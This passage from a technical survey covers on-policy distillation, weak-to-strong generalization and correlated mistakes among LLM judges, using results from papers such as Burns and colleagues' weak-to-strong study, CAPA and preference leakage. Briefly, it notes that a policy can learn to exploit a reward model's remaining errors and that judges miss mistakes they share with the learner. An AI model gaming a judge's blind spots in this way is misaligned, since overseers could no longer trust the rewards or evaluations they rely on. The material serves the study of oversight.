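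The gains may also have come partly from a change in style. The student ran with its thinking mode off, so it didn't begin by writing out long reasoning, and its answers grew to around 12,000 tokens during training. A refined version of the fixed penalty raised its AIME 2024 score from 13.4% to 48.9%, while ordinary distillation raised it to 32.1%. But before this training, the model scored 46.6% with thinking mode on. Suppressing unlikely tokens may have mostly restored an ability the model already had.

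Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* that the choice of teacher matters a great deal. It would hardly matter if suppression were the whole explanation. They trained two students with two teachers each, on either 7,000 problems that both teachers had solved or 7,000 that both had failed. The table shows the change in average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

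| Student | Teacher | Problems both teachers failed | Problems both teachers solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-RL-Math | +13.7 | +13.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | +1.2 | +0.2 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | +6.1 | +4.4 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | +0.0 | −0.6 |

Whether the teacher solved the training problems made little difference, as Ding and Zhang also found. The better teachers had gone through extra reinforcement learning, while the others had been trained by the same recipe as the student. Each teacher attempted each problem only once, so the teachers could probably have solved some of the problems counted as failed.

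Yang, Tang and colleagues argue that the student learns where to keep several lines of reasoning open. At every point in an answer, they measure how uncertain the student and the teacher are about the next token, then correlate the two. In successful runs the correlation rose along with accuracy. In failed runs it was high from the start and soon levelled off, leaving the student little to learn.

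To test whether this pattern causes the gains, they built artificial teachers that combined one teacher's ranking of tokens with another's pattern of uncertainty. The pattern of a successful teacher was enough to improve the student. The correlation measured before training also identified the best teacher for both students, although two students are a small test. Suppression and this account are compatible if a good teacher helps mainly by determining which unlikely tokens to push down and which to leave alone.

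### Why the teacher's confidence is a poor guide

A developer who wants to use only the reliable part of a teacher's signal might start with the teacher's confidence, since its probabilities are already available. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verify Before You Distill* by drawing ten answers from a teacher to each of 2,400 prompts in mathematics and in code. They then measured how well the teacher's confidence separated prompts with at least 70% correct answers from the rest. The AUROC (the same measure as the AUC used earlier to score judges) was 0.73 in mathematics and 0.51 in code; chance is 0.50.

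When most of the teacher's ten answers to a prompt were wrong, the most confident one was wrong 84% of the time in code and 61% in mathematics. Any answer to such prompts is likely to be wrong, so these figures are less informative than the AUROC. They do show that picking the most confident answer does not reliably avoid mistakes. On-policy distillation copies confident mistakes most strongly, because it concentrates the student on the teacher's most probable tokens.

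Token probabilities measure how predictable the text is, and a fluent but wrong derivation can be very predictable. *When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that low confidence is ambiguous too. A teacher may spread its probability over several tokens because it has no good continuation or because it has several.

A teacher's confidence is more useful in some narrow tasks. In *Trust the Right Teacher*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to give the coordinates of a button or other element on a screenshot. Their teacher saw the same screenshot with the target highlighted. The teacher gave its preferred digit an average probability of 0.71 when that digit could still lead to a point inside the target, and 0.30 when it couldn't. Because the teacher is shown where the target is, its uncertainty probably comes mostly from the student having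 already written a wrong digit.

### Testing the teacher on each prompt

Where a checker is available, developers can test the teacher directly. The method proposed by Zhang, Sun and colleagues works as follows for each prompt:

1. The student writes four answers. Meanwhile, the teacher writes three of its own.
2. A checker grades the teacher's three answers.
3. If at least two are right, the student learns from the teacher's signal on every token of its four answers.
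4. Otherwise, the student ignores the teacher and learns from the checker's verdicts on its own answers, through GRPO without the division by the standard deviation.

Checking three of a teacher's answers to a problem is a rough test of whether it can solve that problem. If the teacher solves the problem with probability p and passes by getting at least two answers right, it passes with probability 3p² − 2p³. This is 97% if p is 0.9, 50% if p is 0.5 and 10% if p is 0.2, so a teacher that usually gets the problem wrong will sometimes pass.

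Zhang, Sun and colleagues trained students of two sizes in mathematics, code and instruction following, with a separate specialist teacher for each subject. The table gives the average score on seven benchmarks.

| Student | Before training | Teacher on every prompt | Teacher only where it passes | The teachers themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 45.9 | 54.6 | 56.7 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 58.7 | 62.4 | 63.5 | 64.9 |

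The advantage over the best competing method, which limits the teacher's influence token by token, was only 0.2 points for the smaller student and 0.9 for the larger. The clearest gain was on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The larger student started at 60.0 and reached 60.2 when it used the teacher on every prompt, but it reached 64.0 with the test, above its teacher's 62.7.

Skipping the prompts that the teacher fails gives part of the benefit, and learning from the checker on those prompts gives the rest. In mathematics, the smaller student averaged 62.2 with the teacher on every prompt, 63.5 when it skipped the prompts that the teacher failed, and 64.7 when it learned from the checker on them. For the larger student the figures were 71.6, 71.7 and 72.3, so most of its gain came from the checker. When one small student learned all three subjects together, skipping did slightly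 better than using the checker. On the mathematics prompts that the teacher failed, about 80% of the student's groups of answers contained both right and wrong ones, so the checker usually provided a useful training signal.

In a separate mathematics experiment with five teacher answers per prompt, requiring three correct answers worked best. Requiring all five to be correct discarded too much useful guidance, and on one benchmark the student scored lower than it did with no requirement (52.0 against 54.3).

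In a timed comparison, the extra answers made each training step take 5.9% longer. The increase was small because the teacher's processors are otherwise idle while the student writes. In one run, testing raised their average use from 9.8% to 78.9%.

These results are hard to reconcile with the finding that students learn equally well from problems their teacher fails. One possible reason is that Zhang, Sun and colleagues' students got within a few points of their teachers' scores, while Qwen3-1.7B started far behind its teacher and could gain a lot from the teacher's general way of reasoning. Testing the teacher on each prompt added one or two points, while changing the teacher made a difference of more than 12 points for Qwen3-1.7B, so developers should probably choose the teacher carefully before building a test for each prompt.

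A signal that fails a test can still be useful at a lower weight. Huang, Huang and colleagues checked whether each coordinate digit favoured by the teacher was still compatible with the target. When they also weighted the signal by the teacher's probability, average accuracy was 70.2% without the check, 71.5% when they discarded the signals that failed and 72.2% when they halved them. The check on its own lowered accuracy from 70.4% to 70.0%, but accuracy rose to 71.1% when they also tripled the weight on all coordinate digits. The total weight on the decisive tokens therefore mattered as well as its distribution.

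Developers can also let the checker set the direction of each update and the teacher only its size. In Zhang, Sun and colleagues' experiments, one version of this approach left students below their starting scores in nine of 14 comparisons. In *Can We Trust the Teacher?*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) object that the approach reinforces every step of a successful answer, including harmful ones. They set the direction of the update for each reasoning step by whether the step raises the probability the student assigns to the right answer, and the size by how much new information the step adds. The teacher only determines how that credit is divided among the tokens within the step. Their method had the best overall scores of the five they compared across 11 benchmarks.

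### Should early or late tokens count for more?

Teachers may also be more reliable at some points in an answer than at others. Liu and colleagues studied this in self-distillation, where the teacher is a copy of the student that also sees the correct answer. They took correct solutions by Qwen3-4B and found places where the teacher gave substantial probability to several next tokens. They then inserted each of those tokens in turn and let the student finish without seeing the answer.

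At eight of the 279 places, the student usually failed to recover the right answer, so following the teacher there would have been harmful. These eight places tended to come early, and position separated them from the others with an AUROC of 0.83. Four measures of the teacher's uncertainty scored only between 0.51 and 0.57. The 95% interval for position is wide, from 0.66 to 0.95, because there were only eight harmful cases.

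They therefore gave early tokens less weight:

weight = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(−(r − 0.30)/0.10))

where r is the token's position as a fraction of the answer's length. A token 5% of the way through gets a weight of about 0.31, and one 60% of the way through gets 0.96. This raised accuracy by 1.0 point on AIME 2024 and 1.1 on AIME 2025, but lowered it by 0.6 on another competition. Averaged over four benchmarks, the gain was 0.4 points, with similar gains for two other models.

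Other work suggests, by contrast, that the teacher's corrections are less useful late in an answer. *Less is More* (2026) argues that they get worse as the student's text moves further from anything the teacher would write, and recommends training only on the first part of the answer. In *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026), students trained on one tenth of each answer at a time. They learned the most from early and middle segments, and training on late ones could leave a student worse than before.

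The difference probably comes from which answers each test used. Liu and colleagues considered only correct solutions. Near the end of a correct solution, most of the work is done, so an odd token can do little harm. In ordinary training, many answers have already gone wrong by that point, and the teacher has to score text that follows from a mistake.

Dropping late tokens altogether can also harm training. *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026) tested training on only the first 100 tokens of each answer in mathematics. Accuracy stopped improving after about 50 steps and ended 6.6 points below training on full answers. The student rarely received a signal about when to stop writing, and its answers grew to about 20,000 tokens, with 57% reaching the length limit. Training on tokens chosen at random from the whole answer avoided this and came within a point of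 full training.

### Fading the teacher as the student improves

A fixed teacher can become harmful simply because the student gets better. Suppose the teacher gives the correct token a probability of 95%. If the student gives it 60%, the advantage is positive and the student improves. Once the student reaches 99%, the same teacher pushes that probability back down.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation*, found that a teacher's signals became less reliable as its student improved. They studied models that transcribe page images, which tend to correct misprints instead of copying them. The teacher was given the reference transcription and scored checkpoints of a student trained by GRPO alone. As the share of altered words that the student copied faithfully rose from 7% to 98%, the ratio of helpful to harmful teacher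 signals on those words fell from 12.57 to 0.114. At that final ratio, about nine in ten signals were harmful, excluding those too small to count.

Their method combines GRPO with distillation and weakens the teacher in two ways. If any of the student's answers to a prompt earns a reward of at least 0.95, distillation stops for that prompt. Otherwise, its strength depends on the average reward R of the group:

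strength = (e^(−κR) − e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ))

The strength falls from 1 when the average reward R is 0 to 0 when R is 1, and a larger κ makes it fall faster. In the experiments, it was down to 1.8% at an R of 0.9. That corresponds to a κ of 3, which would give a strength of 18% at an R of 0.5.

The table shows the share of altered words copied correctly on CHAOS-Bench, a set of 500 pages from academic papers with corrupted characters.

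| Student | GRPO alone | GRPO with a constant teacher | GRPO with a fading teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 51.5% | 55.5% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 52.6% | 41.7% | 56.4% |

A teacher signal of constant strength helped one student but lowered the other's score by almost 11 points. Even for the first student, only one of the four constant strengths that Wang, Huang and colleagues tried did better than GRPO alone. The fading version also reduces the signal wherever the student assigns low probability to the teacher's preferred token, so fading accounts for only part of the difference between the constant and fading versions.

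The average reward is a coarse measure of what a student still needs, because a student can have mastered one step of a problem and not the next. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) defines a good teacher separately for each point in an answer, as one that puts more probability than the student does on the tokens that lead to success. Sabbaghi and colleagues build a training method on a similar idea. They weight each token the teacher might choose by

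the student's chance of success after that token − the student's chance of success if it continues as usual

Measuring this directly would require the student to finish the answer many times from every point, so Sabbaghi and colleagues estimate it from the student's ordinary answers and their final rewards. When an answer succeeds, training reinforces its tokens, especially those the teacher also favours, and makes the teacher's alternatives less likely; when an answer fails, training does the reverse. The teacher's influence therefore changes automatically as the student learns.

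With Qwen3-1.7B as the student and Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the teacher, ordinary distillation improved quickly in mathematics and then levelled off, while the weighted version kept improving. It finished 2.4 points ahead of the best alternative on AIME 2024. In code, the weighted version scored highest on one measure of Python programming, but ordinary distillation did better on a test covering seven programming languages.

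## How can a student surpass a weaker supervisor?

Sometimes the supervisor is weaker than the student from the start, as when a small model labels data for a large one or people grade work they can't fully follow. A student that copied such a supervisor perfectly would end up no better than it. To do better, the student has to learn the task from the supervisor's labels while giving different answers from some of them.

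Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether this happens. They worked at OpenAI and wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, so they let a small model stand in for the people:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have it label new examples.
3. Fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels.
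4. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find the ceiling.

They measured success as

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In one image-recognition experiment, the supervisor's accuracy was 56.6%, the student's was 64.2% and the ceiling was 74.9%. The student recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or 42%.

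The main experiments used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Best improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes/no language questions | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80%, by rewarding the student's own confident answers |
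| Best first move in chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the two models were close in size | Higher for large students, by training models of intermediate size in turn |
| Predicting preferences between ChatGPT answers | About 10%, almost never over 20% | 30–40%, by first training on the conversations without labels and stopping at the ideal moment |

The preference task is the closest of the three to how developers train chatbots, and it had the worst results. The measure also compares the student only with its supervisor, so it doesn't show when fine-tuning leaves the student worse than it was before. In chess, some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

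### Larger students copied fewer mistakes

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisors less often, especially on examples the supervisor had got wrong, even though larger students have more capacity to imitate a supervisor's mistakes. Pretrained models may find it hard to fit a smaller model's mistakes from limited data.

The students still copied some of their supervisors' errors. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell before it had gone through the data once. Stopping at the best moment, which takes correct labels to find, would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the performance gap on that task and 15 on the language tasks.

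How much a student copies its supervisor's mistakes also depends on the kind of mistake. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same accuracy but different errors. Students often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random, but they picked up the errors quickly when the labels were wrong on the longest inputs. In a simplified experiment where the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly, the student barely improved on the supervisor.

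### Rewarding the student's own confident answers

The method behind the best language results, an auxiliary confidence loss, changes the target that the student trains on:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own answer

The student's own answer is its current probability rounded to 0 or 1. The weight α rises from 0 to 0.5 (0.75 for the largest students) over the first fifth of training.

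Suppose the supervisor gives a 30% probability that a statement is true, and the student gives 80%. Ordinary training pulls the student towards 30%, and so towards the opposite answer. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training makes the student slightly more confident. Even if the supervisor gave 0%, the target would only fall to 0.75, so the supervisor can no longer overturn the student's answer. Early in training, when α is still small, the student mostly follows the supervisor's labels and can learn from them what the task is.

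A student can become more accurate by agreeing less with its supervisor, if it disagrees where the supervisor is wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that the supervisor is right on 70 of 100 yes/no questions. The student agrees with 66 of the correct answers and copies 18 of the 30 mistakes, so it agrees with the supervisor 84% of the time. It is right on 78 questions: those 66 plus the 12 where it avoids the supervisor's mistake. If the confidence loss cuts the copied mistakes to nine, agreement falls to 75% and accuracy rises to 87%. In a few of the real experiments, the student also ended up agreeing with the truth more often than with the labels it had trained on.

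With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The loss gives extra weight to the student's own answers whether or not they are right, so it hurts performance when those answers are too unreliable. It did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students, and it sometimes hurt when the two models were close in size or when larger models did worse on a dataset even when trained on correct labels. The rounding threshold also assumes a known share of "yes" answers, which limits the method to tasks with a few fixed options.

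*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared the confidence loss with ordinary training for six pairs of GPT-2 or Qwen models. The confidence loss raised accuracy for all six students on HH-RLHF, by up to 1.7 points, where ordinary training gave 66% to 68%. It lowered accuracy for five of the six on CAI-Harmless, where ordinary training already gave 93% to 96%.

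### Why disagreement can measure improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a simple relationship for tasks where the model predicts a number:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

A model's error here is the average squared difference between its predictions and the truth. The misfit is the average squared difference between the supervisor's predictions and the trained student's.

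Suppose there are only two inputs, with true values 1 and 0, so that the truth is the point (1, 0). The supervisor predicts (1.2, 0.5). The student's features only let it express points of the form (a, 0). With two inputs we can use sums instead of averages:

supervisor's error = 0.2² + 0.5² = 0.29

student's training loss = (a − 1.2)² + 0.5²

The loss is lowest when a is 1.2, so the student predicts (1.2, 0). Its misfit is 0.25 and its error is 0.2² = 0.04, which equals 0.29 − 0.25. The student can't express the error of 0.5, so it drops that error and keeps only the error of 0.2.

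The student's prediction is the point on its line closest to the supervisor's, also called the projection. The truth, the student and the supervisor form a right-angled triangle, so the result is Pythagoras's theorem. The proof for other sets starts from an identity for any supervisor W, student S and truth T:

|W − T|² = |W − S|² + |S − T|² + 2(W − S)·(S − T)

If the last term were negative, moving S slightly towards T would bring it closer to W. But S is the closest point to W that the student can express, so the last term is at least zero, which gives the inequality. The argument requires that the student can express every point between S and T. That holds if the student can express T and the set of points it can express is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. The set is convex if developers keep the student's internal features fixed and train only a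 final linear layer.

Without the first condition, the student can be worse than the supervisor. If the truth were (1, 0.3), for example, the supervisor's error would be 0.08 and the student's 0.13, even though the misfit would still be 0.25. Charikar and colleagues therefore add a residual to the right-hand side for realistic cases. The residual shrinks as the student becomes able to approximate the truth more closely and as it is trained on more labels.

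In experiments on predicting the properties of molecules, the student's improvement over its supervisor was close to its misfit, which is how much its predictions differed from the supervisor's. In simulations where the better model was the supervisor, the misfit instead matched how much worse the student was than the supervisor. Disagreement is a good sign only if the student's features suit the task better than the supervisor's do.

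### Beyond squared error

Most of the original experiments used classification tasks, for which developers train models with cross-entropy. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the inequality to this case. They measured misfit as the KL divergence from student to supervisor, the reverse of the direction that ordinary training minimises. Because ordinary classifiers don't form a convex set, Mulgund and Pabbaraju trained a weighted average of up to 100 classifiers on the student's fixed features. This adds a residual term to the inequality, which shrinks as the number of classifiers grows.

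When GPT-2 supervised larger versions of itself, larger students had a larger misfit and a lower loss. But their improvement over the supervisor was smaller than the misfit, mainly because even the best student could not match the true labels exactly. When Mulgund and Pabbaraju instead measured errors against the best student's predictions, the improvement and the misfit were much closer. Their guarantee applies to the loss, and a lower loss usually, but not always, means more correct answers.

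Xu and colleagues removed both conditions by averaging over the randomness in how supervisor and student are trained. Their residual is zero if the student's predictions match the average prediction of all the supervisors that could have produced that student. Such a student has learned what those supervisors have in common rather than the quirks of one. In line with this, students trained on the averaged predictions of several supervisors had a lower loss than students trained on those of a single supervisor. For cross-entropy, their inequality also favours students that make confident predictions, which is a theoretical reason for the confidence loss to work.

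### What stops a powerful student from copying?

The projection argument seems to imply that a powerful student should gain nothing, because a student that can express everything the supervisor predicts has zero misfit and becomes a copy. Burns and colleagues made the same point about unlimited training data. So when a large student does surpass its supervisor, something other than limited capacity must keep it from copying.

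Having a limited number of labels could keep a student from copying its supervisor's mistakes. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), supervisor and student are linear models that can express exactly the same functions, but the student is trained on too few of the supervisor's labels to reproduce it exactly. Limiting the length of training could also help. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyses networks in which the student learns the supervisor's simpler patterns first. If training stops in time, the more complicated patterns, which include many of the supervisor's mistakes, have barely affected the student. Collecting more weak labels or training for longer could therefore make a student worse.

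A penalty on large weights can have a similar effect. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) studies ridge regression, which uses such a penalty to avoid fitting noise. If the supervisor's penalty was too small, its predictions contain noise that the student's penalty can partly remove. If the supervisor's penalty was at or above the best value, a student with the same kind of penalty cannot beat it, because the student's penalty can only shrink the useful part of the signal further. A student with a different kind of penalty that suits the task better can beat even a well-tuned supervisor.

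### The best supervisor depends on the student

If a student drops some of its supervisor's errors and keeps others, the supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to how well the student will do. Suppose a second supervisor in the earlier example predicts (1.3, 0). Its error is 0.09, compared with 0.29 for the first. But its student would copy it exactly and also have an error of 0.09, while the first supervisor's student has an error of 0.04.

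Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, generalize this for squared error and students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels. A supervisor's value depends on its errors after they pass through the student's learning rule. This also affects how developers should combine supervisors. Suppose a third supervisor predicts (0.8, 0.9), with an error of 0.85. Averaging its prediction with the first supervisor's gives (1.0, 0.7), which has an error of 0.49, compared with 0.29 for the first supervisor alone. Yet a student trained on that average would predict (1, 0) and make no error. Weighting supervisors by their own accuracy ignores how their errors affect the student, and Li and Cai prove that it can make the student's avoidable error arbitrarily many times larger than the best weights would.

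The examples are mathematical, and all the experiments use synthetic data. In one simulation, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they were structured. The idea also fits earlier evidence, based on a similarity measure called CAPA, that students gain more from supervisors whose knowledge complements their own.

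### Why unlabelled data can't settle the matter

If a developer trains a student on each supervisor's labels, comparing all their predictions won't show which student is best, even on millions of unlabelled inputs. In the example, the developer sees the first supervisor predict (1.2, 0.5) and its student predict (1.2, 0). If the truth is (1, 0), the student's error is 0.04 and the supervisor's is 0.29. If the truth is (1, 0.5), the predictions are the same but the errors are swapped.

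Li and Cai construct a similar pair of situations with two supervisors, in which both the sign of the improvement and the best weights for combining the supervisors are reversed. Without trusted labels, any method for deciding whether the student beats its supervisor will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two situations. Agreement between the supervisors doesn't help, because it shows only how their errors differ, not what error they share.

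The missing information is fairly small, however. The student's improvement over its supervisor can be written as

supervisor² − student² − 2 × truth × (supervisor − student)

added up over the inputs. Only the last term involves the truth. In the example, the first two terms give 1.69 − 1.44 = 0.25. The last is 0 if the truth is (1, 0) and 0.5 if it is (1, 0.5), so the improvement is 0.25 or −0.25. With many inputs, developers can estimate the average of the last term from a random sample with trusted labels. Confirming an improvement half as large takes about four times as many labels.

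Choosing weights for several supervisors also takes relatively few trusted labels. With five supervisors, the student has to learn at most four numbers, however many features it has. The expected error from imperfect weights falls in inverse proportion to the number of trusted labels. Li and Cai also show that weak supervisors help most when trusted labels are scarce relative to the complexity of the task and the best combination of supervisors captures most of the truth. As with a biased teacher and noisy outcomes, enough trusted labels make the weaker source unnecessary.

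### Was the original test too easy?

One of the main objections to Burns and colleagues' set-up, which they raised themselves, is that there was no particular reason for their students to be good at predicting a small model's mistakes. Future models will probably be very good at predicting human mistakes, since they learn from human writing. To test an extreme version of this, they added the supervisor's answer to every prompt, which made copying trivial. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 5% with the confidence loss. The finding that larger students copy fewer mistakes may therefore not carry over to human supervisors.

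Another objection is that the students had probably seen similar tasks, with good human answers, during pretraining. The image experiment avoids this problem because its students had learned from pictures without labels. Later theory suggests that pretraining is nevertheless essential. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a student can surpass its supervisor if pretraining has brought it close enough to a good solution. The student improves at first, then levels off at a point set by the supervisor's bias. In a theoretical model by Moniri and Hassani, the student already knows a hard pattern from pretraining and learns an easier, task-specific one from its supervisor. If this is how students surpass their supervisors, weak labels mostly bring out abilities the students already have, and should help much less with abilities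 they lack.

The original experiments also covered only short answers. For longer ones, imitating a weaker model seems to do more harm. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that distilling directly from weaker models pulls a strong student down towards their level. Its method instead applies the difference between a better and a worse weak model to the student's own base model. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, use a checker to decide which updates to make, then strengthen the part of each update that points the same way as the weak teacher's own training did. Their students improved with fewer updates than existing methods needed, and gave answers more like those of models trained by the checker alone than those of the weak teacher. But a student with a checker doesn't depend on its weak supervisor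 to identify correct answers, so this result is weak evidence about tasks that nobody can check.

Another approach is to train only on the weak labels most likely to be right. Burns and colleagues kept the labels that the supervisor was most confident about, but this stopped helping once the labels were 70% to 80% accurate. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead trains a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether each label is correct. Each student then supervises a larger one, and this chain worked better than training the largest student directly on the first supervisor's labels. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, a chain without such filtering clearly helped only in chess.

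Burns and colleagues did not test whether a reward model trained on weak labels stays reliable when a policy is trained to maximise its reward. They measured only the reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons. This accuracy can stay high while a policy learns to exploit the remaining errors.

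## What happens when supervisors share mistakes with each other or with the learner?

Adding a second judge helps only if its mistakes fall on different answers from the first judge's. Suppose half of a policy's answers are right, and a judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. An answer that this judge accepts is right 82% of the time. If a second judge has the same error rates but errs independently, an answer that both accept is right 95% of the time. If the second judge makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the figure stays at 82%, no matter how many such judges are added.

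A judge without a reference answer tends to accept whatever it would have answered itself, so it can miss mistakes it shares with the learner. Suppose the learner gets 30 of 100 questions wrong, and the judge would give the same wrong answer to 20 of those 30. Its false positive rate on this learner could then be about 67%, even if it catches nearly every mistake by a model with different weaknesses. Training would reinforce those 20 answers, and nothing in the reward would show that they are wrong.

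### Measuring the overlap in mistakes

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so raw agreement says little about shared mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA):

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

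It has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but the expected agreement comes from the two models' accuracy. For multiple-choice questions with m options,

observed agreement = average over questions of Σ p₁(option) × p₂(option)

expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to each option, and a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities they give to the correct option. The last term assumes that independent models would spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.

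A CAPA of zero means two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 four-option questions correctly, with full confidence every time. Their expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. They are both right on 60 questions and both wrong on 20, and they choose the same wrong option on 15 of those 20. Their observed agreement is 0.75, so CAPA is (0.75 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.48. If they never chose the same wrong option, CAPA would be about 0.17. An older measure, error consistency, counts any two wrong answers as agreement, so it would be 0.52 in both cases.

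### Judges favour models that resemble them

Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without reference answers. They used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure each model's accuracy and its CAPA with each judge. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice versions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

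Judges accepted more answers from models similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between a model's acceptance rate and its similarity to the judge. Part of this correlation comes from accuracy, since more accurate models also resemble these judges more. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.45 for judges with at least 32 billion parameters, and between 0.60 and 0.65 for smaller ones. Excluding a judge's own answers therefore isn't enough to make a comparison fair. A bias towards similar models doesn't necessarily grow during training, though. Wang, Du and colleagues detected no extra exploitation when a policy and its reward model shared a base model.

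Similarity also matters when one model labels training data for another. Goel and colleagues repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The less alike the supervisor and the untrained student were on a task, the more the student gained from the supervisor's labels. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in the two models' accuracy.

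| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Smaller supervisor, already trained on the task | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Questions that the supervisor or the student trained on correct labels gets right | 89.2% |

The last row is higher than the one above it because the supervisor answers some questions correctly that even a student trained on correct labels gets wrong. On those questions, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 42% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge that passed from supervisor to student. Some of those correct answers could be luck, because a student choosing between a few fixed answers will sometimes guess right. The results are correlations, because the researchers did not make a model less similar while keeping its ability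 constant.

### Better models make more similar mistakes

Developers usually want the most capable judge they can afford, and capable models tend to share mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA, a measure of how much models' mistakes overlap, rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Question difficulty explained little of the rise, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

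*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found the same pattern with a simpler measure, the rate at which two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This rate was 42% among 349 models on one public leaderboard, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 71 models on another leaderboard, it was 60%, compared with 33%. Agreement above the random rate is expected because some wrong options are more tempting than others, so the differences between pairs of models are more informative.

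On the first leaderboard, models from the same developer agreed 6.6 points more often, and models with the same architecture agreed 7.6 points more often. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 5 points more often than two average ones. On the second leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy was associated with 13.5 points more agreement, and a shared developer with only 2.2 points more. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

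Faulty answer keys may account for some of this. If a key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and be marked as making the same mistake. Such questions make up a larger share of the "errors" of accurate models. Faulty keys wouldn't explain why two models by the same developer are more alike.

### Preference leakage

Models can also share preferences, which matter when a question has no single right answer. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the model that wrote a student model's training data is related to the judge that later grades the student. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned copies of a student model on each set of answers, then had the same three models judge the resulting students against each other.

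The preference leakage score measures how much each judge favours its own student:

excess for a student = (win rate from its own judge − average win rate) / average win rate

Each student's win rate is averaged over the two judges in the comparison, and the score is the mean of the two students' excesses over their averages. If GPT-4o's student wins 60% of contests when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges, its average is 50% and its excess is 20%, because 60% is one-fifth higher than 50%. The table gives scores for Mistral-7B students trained on data from GPT-4o and from Gemini, or from models related to them.

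| How the writer of the data is related to the judge | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers, other prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The score was close to zero for students of GPT-4o and LLaMA, even when each model judged its own students. The score compares two judges, so it can't detect a preference they share. This result may mean only that the two judges have similar preferences.

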